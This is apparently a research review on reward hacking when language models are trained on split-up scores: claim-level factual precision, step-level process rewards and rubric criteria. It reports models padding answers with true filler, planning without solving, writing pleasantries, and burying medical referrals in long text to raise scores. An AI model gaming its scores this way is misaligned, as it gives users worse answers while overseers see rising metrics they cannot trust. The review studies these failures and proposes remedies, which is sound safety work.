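Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how far padding can raise factual precision. They wrote examples of two kinds of bad biography, one made of uninformative facts and the other of easy facts repeated in different words. They used Mistral 7B to generate more texts in each style, then fine-tuned Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 to write like this when given an ordinary request for a biography. The last column of the table gives the scores after a filter, also called CORE, chose which claims to check.

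| Model | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no extra training | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained on uninformative text | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained on repetitive text | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on uninformative text | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained on repetitive text | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 can produce few correct facts about the people in these biographies, yet with uninformative text it outscored ordinary Mistral by 28 points. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model must be able to produce at least one true fact before repeating it can raise the score.

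CORE sits between the decomposer and the verifier:

1. The decomposer extracts claims as usual.
2. A language model estimates how surprising each claim is to someone who already knows what is true of almost any subject, for example that the person exists, breathes or is famous.
3. A second model checks whether any claim implies another. If it does, the filter may keep only one of the two.
4. An optimiser picks the permitted set of claims with the highest total surprise, and the verifier checks only those. Most of the chosen claims must also follow from the original text.

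If *H* is the list of things true of almost any subject, the weight of a claim *c* is:

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big)$$

The filter drops any claim that is certain for any person, because its weight is about zero. The rule about implication also undoes some very fine splits. From a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, a decomposer might extract that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held that post on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. The last claim implies the other three, so CORE keeps only one of the four, normally the most specific. If the year were wrong, the sentence would score 0 of 1 instead of 3 of 4.

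The filter also affects ordinary text. It lowered the precision that SAFE measured on unpadded medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. A developer who adopts CORE should therefore compare CORE scores only with other CORE scores.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately taught these models to pad, so their results show that the score can be exploited, but not whether a model would start padding by itself. That could be tested with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only the reward.

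### Training on factuality scores

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes such an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and a faster version of VeriScore. For a response with *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, the full reward is:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \, \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the untrained model's answer}]$$

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and a language model judges relevance. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also rewards length. A response whose only claim is true earns 0.5 from this term, while ten true claims earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98.

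The researchers trained versions with different terms switched on. The table gives averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
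| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding a reward for detail also raised precision, even though more detail usually means more mistakes. Precision rose because the model added general statements, which are plentiful and nearly always true. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney, offered more information on immigration law, and listed many correct facts about it.

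This is learned exploitation, because the score rose, the preference for the answers fell, and nobody had shown the model any padded text. But padding explains only a small part of the gain in precision, since the model kept 23 of the 25 points it had gained from the precision reward alone when the relevance term was added. The recovery in the win rate is weaker evidence, because the relevance term and the win rate measure almost the same thing, although different models do the scoring. No humans checked any of the results.

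Amatya and colleagues retrained the same kind of model with about a tenth of the original number of training steps. They confirmed that the reward increases with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, and they call this reward hacking. But the share of biographies containing such claims was no higher for their model than for the other models that gave long answers. Precision rose by only one to three points, so the run was probably too short to show what longer training would do.

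A model can also raise precision by becoming vaguer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares a model trained on VeriScore with one trained on a binary reward, which passes or fails a whole response. The VeriScore model wrote more superficial, higher-level text, while the other kept its detail. The evidence is a few chosen examples, but they fit the incentives. Under factual precision, replacing a risky specific claim with a safe general one always raises the expected score. Under the binary reward, the replacement helps only if it turns a fail into a pass, and adding safe filler never helps.

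All-or-nothing rewards still favour saying less, so *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines one with penalties for formatting and information density. Before penalties, a response earns 1 if the reference material supports every claim and 0 otherwise. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* instead adds recall, measured against a checklist of facts that the model could already state correctly before training. Facts about immigration law would not raise recall on a question about Leon Wildes, though they would still raise precision.

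### Training on step scores

The model has more control over the split when the units are steps, because it writes the steps that the process reward model (PRM) scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen models on mathematics problems with PRM scores and found three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause.

In the first kind, the model learned to write about how it would solve a problem without solving it. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. Consider an invented solution with three planning steps, one correct calculation, one wrong calculation and a wrong answer. Positive credit makes a step more likely in future, and negative credit makes it less likely. (The example leaves out the baseline that training normally subtracts.)

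| Step | PRM score | Credit from summing | Credit from the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| Chooses a method | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Lists the stages | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Correct calculation | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Wrong answer | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Summing reinforces all the planning and discourages all the calculation, including the correct step. A response that stopped after the planning would receive a total of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for the full attempt, and more planning would raise the total further.

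Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum. If *w* is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step *t* is:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

When training uses the minimum step reward instead of the sum, every step up to the worst one shares its penalty, and an extra planning step adds nothing to the total. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, training with sums collapsed at about step 25. By step 80 the model averaged around 30% on five mathematics tests, below the 39.5% it had scored before training. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and its best saved version averaged 49.3%.

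In the second kind of hacking, the most direct case of a model changing its own split, the model learned to put its whole solution into one step, which left the PRM with a single unit to score. This happened because in some runs the researchers subtracted a baseline once for every step. The baseline was the average reward per step in other answers to the same problem. If two answers each have a total reward of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1, the answer with two steps keeps 0.4, while the one with six keeps nothing. Calculating the baseline by token, and dividing by the maximum length instead of the number of steps, removed the advantage of having few steps.

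In the third kind, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all instead of a solution. A PRM scores a step from the text up to that point, so the score could not reflect that no solution would follow. The pleasantries contained no mathematical errors and received high scores.

The minimum rule does not prevent this and may encourage it. In the invented example, the full attempt has a minimum of −0.7, while a response that stops after planning has a minimum of 0.8. Under this rule, a response can't raise its score by adding good steps, but it can still do so by leaving out risky ones. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed this way, and with the minimum rule the failure came at step 270.

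To remedy this, Cheng and colleagues supplied the correct final answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. On those problems the model also earned a *verifiable reward*, which is 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, so "Thank you" earns 0. Training was then about as stable as when every problem had a verifiable reward.

The mixture also had the highest average score, 53.3%, compared with 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for verifiable rewards alone. Nearly all of that lead comes from one test, AMC23, on which the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, the averages are 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The mixture also led by two to three points with two other Qwen models, but its main benefit was stability.

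Even with known answers, training was not safe in every setting. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step rewards, long and repetitive solutions with correct final answers began to appear at training step 361, and training collapsed four steps later. The researchers then gave such solutions no reward, but the model produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found a similar pattern in an AI agent that edits film trailers over dozens of turns. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for the finished edit and a separate reward for each turn. The turn rewards improved the agent's use of tools at first. Later, the turn rewards kept rising while the agent reasoned at excessive length, repeated tool calls and finished fewer tasks. Reducing the weight of the turn rewards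 to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50 kept the early benefit. With this change, the overall score rose from 0.284 before training to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on the finished edit alone.

### Training on rubric criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a large gap between the trained score and an independent check when a model is trained with rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical questions. A judge checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results. They then measured two scores on HealthBench. *Rubric coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training and include, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

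Training raised rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which is that the referral should not be buried in a long text. Judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

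The cause was visible in the reward before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the effect of a paraphrase. The same experiment covers two of the three claims, because the edits show that the score can be exploited and the training run shows that a model learned to exploit it.

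A weighted sum pays the same for a reminder to drink water as for an equally weighted decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance. The reminder is much easier to get right. To change this, the researchers grouped the criteria into two to five *dimensions* that follow the stages of a consultation, and a dimension earns its points only if all its criteria hold. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of meeting criterion *i*, and the chances are independent, the gain from improving one criterion in a group with weight *W* is:

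$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} \propto W \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

Suppose a group has two easy criteria that the model meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time. Under a sum with equal weights, a small improvement on any of them raises the score by the same amount. In the group, the improvement is multiplied by the rates at which the model meets the other two criteria. An improvement on the hard criterion therefore counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the group's weight, which is 4.5 times the 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an equal improvement on an easy one.

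Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the dimension's points. The table compares ProRubric with other rewards. Each trained result is an average of three runs, and most results vary by one to four points between runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Rubric coverage |
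|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, scored as one list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring them as one list recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the loss. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

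In medicine, ProRubric did no better than the much simpler method of giving the judge the whole list. It had an advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2. Its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. Ordinary supervised training on example answers from the same dataset led to much higher appropriateness (66.3) and roughly matched ProRubric's coverage, but it lowered the model's scores on separate medical and science exams by more than five points each.

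### Bad aggregation or missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar reversal a few months earlier and explained it differently. It separates the verifier's errors from gaps in the rubric.

To measure verifier errors, they asked three stronger models to check criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, at 33% of cases, was passing a criterion with several requirements when the response had met only some of them. ProRubric may be prone to this error because its grouping creates units with several requirements. Grouping gives the model less to gain from easy criteria but makes each verdict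 harder to get right.

The problem persisted even with a good verifier, GPT-OSS 120B. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts, but judges from the same model families that did not use it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

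Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics contain. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% was on criteria that depended on correctness or the absence of a fault. After training, the model met more of the first kind of criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer can mislead or ramble.

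The ProRubric experiment is better evidence of cause, because it changed the aggregation and left the criteria alone. Mahmoud and colleagues found only correlations and say that they did not test a single mechanism. But aggregation accounts for less than half of the medical loss. ProRubric suggests that the rest arises because points still add up across dimensions. One row of the table counts against this explanation, because appropriateness was still only 36.9 with a single dimension, where there is nothing to add up.

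Missing criteria could explain that remainder. If nothing in a rubric penalises a buried referral, an answer that buries one can pass however the grader combines the verdicts. The failure clauses were meant to fill such gaps, but they added just 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Missing criteria could still be the explanation, since a model wrote the clauses in advance and may have missed faults that training later produced. A more direct test would keep the weighted sum and add criteria for faults seen in trained models' answers.

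What the criteria ask for also matters. When criteria were scored separately and combined in a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and practical writing. The researchers could not fully explain that rise.

### How training comes across a loophole

A model needs no insight to learn exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a rubric judge, so that it gave a bonus for certain words, kind wishes, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained Qwen3 4B on two datasets with one flaw at a time, for eight runs in total, and tracked the score with and without the bonus.

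Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs, beginning between step 68 and step 478. The timing depended on whether good answers contained the rewarded feature early in training. On an instruction-following dataset, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise appearing were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two runs the feature was too rare for the model to produce it by chance and receive the bonus.

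The same mechanism should apply to faults in a split, although these flaws are of a different kind. Models already pad with true statements, add advice and write a plan before a solution in ordinary good answers, so training can reinforce these habits from the start. A strange output that no model writes spontaneously would be harder for training to find, even if it scored perfectly.

### Looking for a plan

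None of these experiments shows a model working out how its output will be split and writing accordingly, but most were not designed to look for this. The ProRubric models produced no visible reasoning before answering, so there was none to check for signs of a plan.

The factuality model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers had another model label the strategies in responses to 3,920 training prompts. Common strategies included general ways of composing an answer, such as synthesis, summarising, explanation, definition and comparison. The researchers did not check whether the reasoning mentioned a scorer or a count of claims, so the lack of any such finding is only weak evidence that it never did.

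Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to measuring whether models learn to exploit the split. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rose during training, so the model increasingly wrote as if it had the rubric in front of it. The result doesn't show whether the model planned this or had only formed a habit. With the weak verifier, the likelihood stopped rising partway through training while the reward continued to rise, which suggests that the later gains in reward came from the verifier's mistakes.

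Selection is enough to explain the repetition that Cheng and colleagues' detector missed, although it looks more like strategy. Repetitive answers lost their reward only when the detector caught them, so the ones it missed became more common.

A better test would separate knowledge of the split from habits learned in training. Researchers could train a model on claim-by-claim scores and then tell it, without further training, that a reader will judge the next answer whole. If the padding stopped at once, and simply asking for a good answer did not have the same effect, the model would probably be using information about how overseers score it. Researchers could also search its reasoning for references to claims, steps or criteria as ways to earn points. A model trained for long enough might stop mentioning them, so finding none would be weaker evidence than finding some.

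### From small models to frontier training

Most of the trained models in these studies have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. The finding that the scores can be exploited carries over to frontier models most easily, because it follows from the scoring formulas. For example, adding a true filler claim raises factual precision whichever model writes it. OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench suggests that frontier models also gain points from longer answers.

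Learned exploitation is harder to extrapolate to larger models. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-verifier experiment with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In all three, the share of newly credited criteria that the stronger judges rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, with no sign that larger models were less prone to exploitation. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, which hints that the problem may persist in much larger models.

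A more capable model could exploit the split less or more. Part of the damage in the medical experiment came from a small model that could not reliably make the difficult decision and collected easy points instead. A frontier model may earn the points for that decision, but the remaining points may be mostly for extra material, so it would still have an incentive to pad. A stronger model can also produce patterns that a weak one cannot. In Wang and colleagues' study, Qwen3 4B produced the favoured layout only 66% of the time when told to use it, and its exploitation of that flaw grew unusually slowly.

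Frontier developers can also use better safeguards than these experiments had, including stronger verifiers, several kinds of reward at once, and people who read the results. The gap in strength between verifier and model may matter more than the size of either. GPT-OSS 120B worked well as a verifier for a 7-billion-parameter model, but a developer training its strongest model has no stronger one to verify it.

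Developers could settle much of this question with data they probably already collect. For each checkpoint of a training run, they would need to publish the unit-based score alongside the preferences of blind judges who compare whole answers without seeing the units or the rubric. The comparison would have to start early, because appropriateness in the medical experiment fell by 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.
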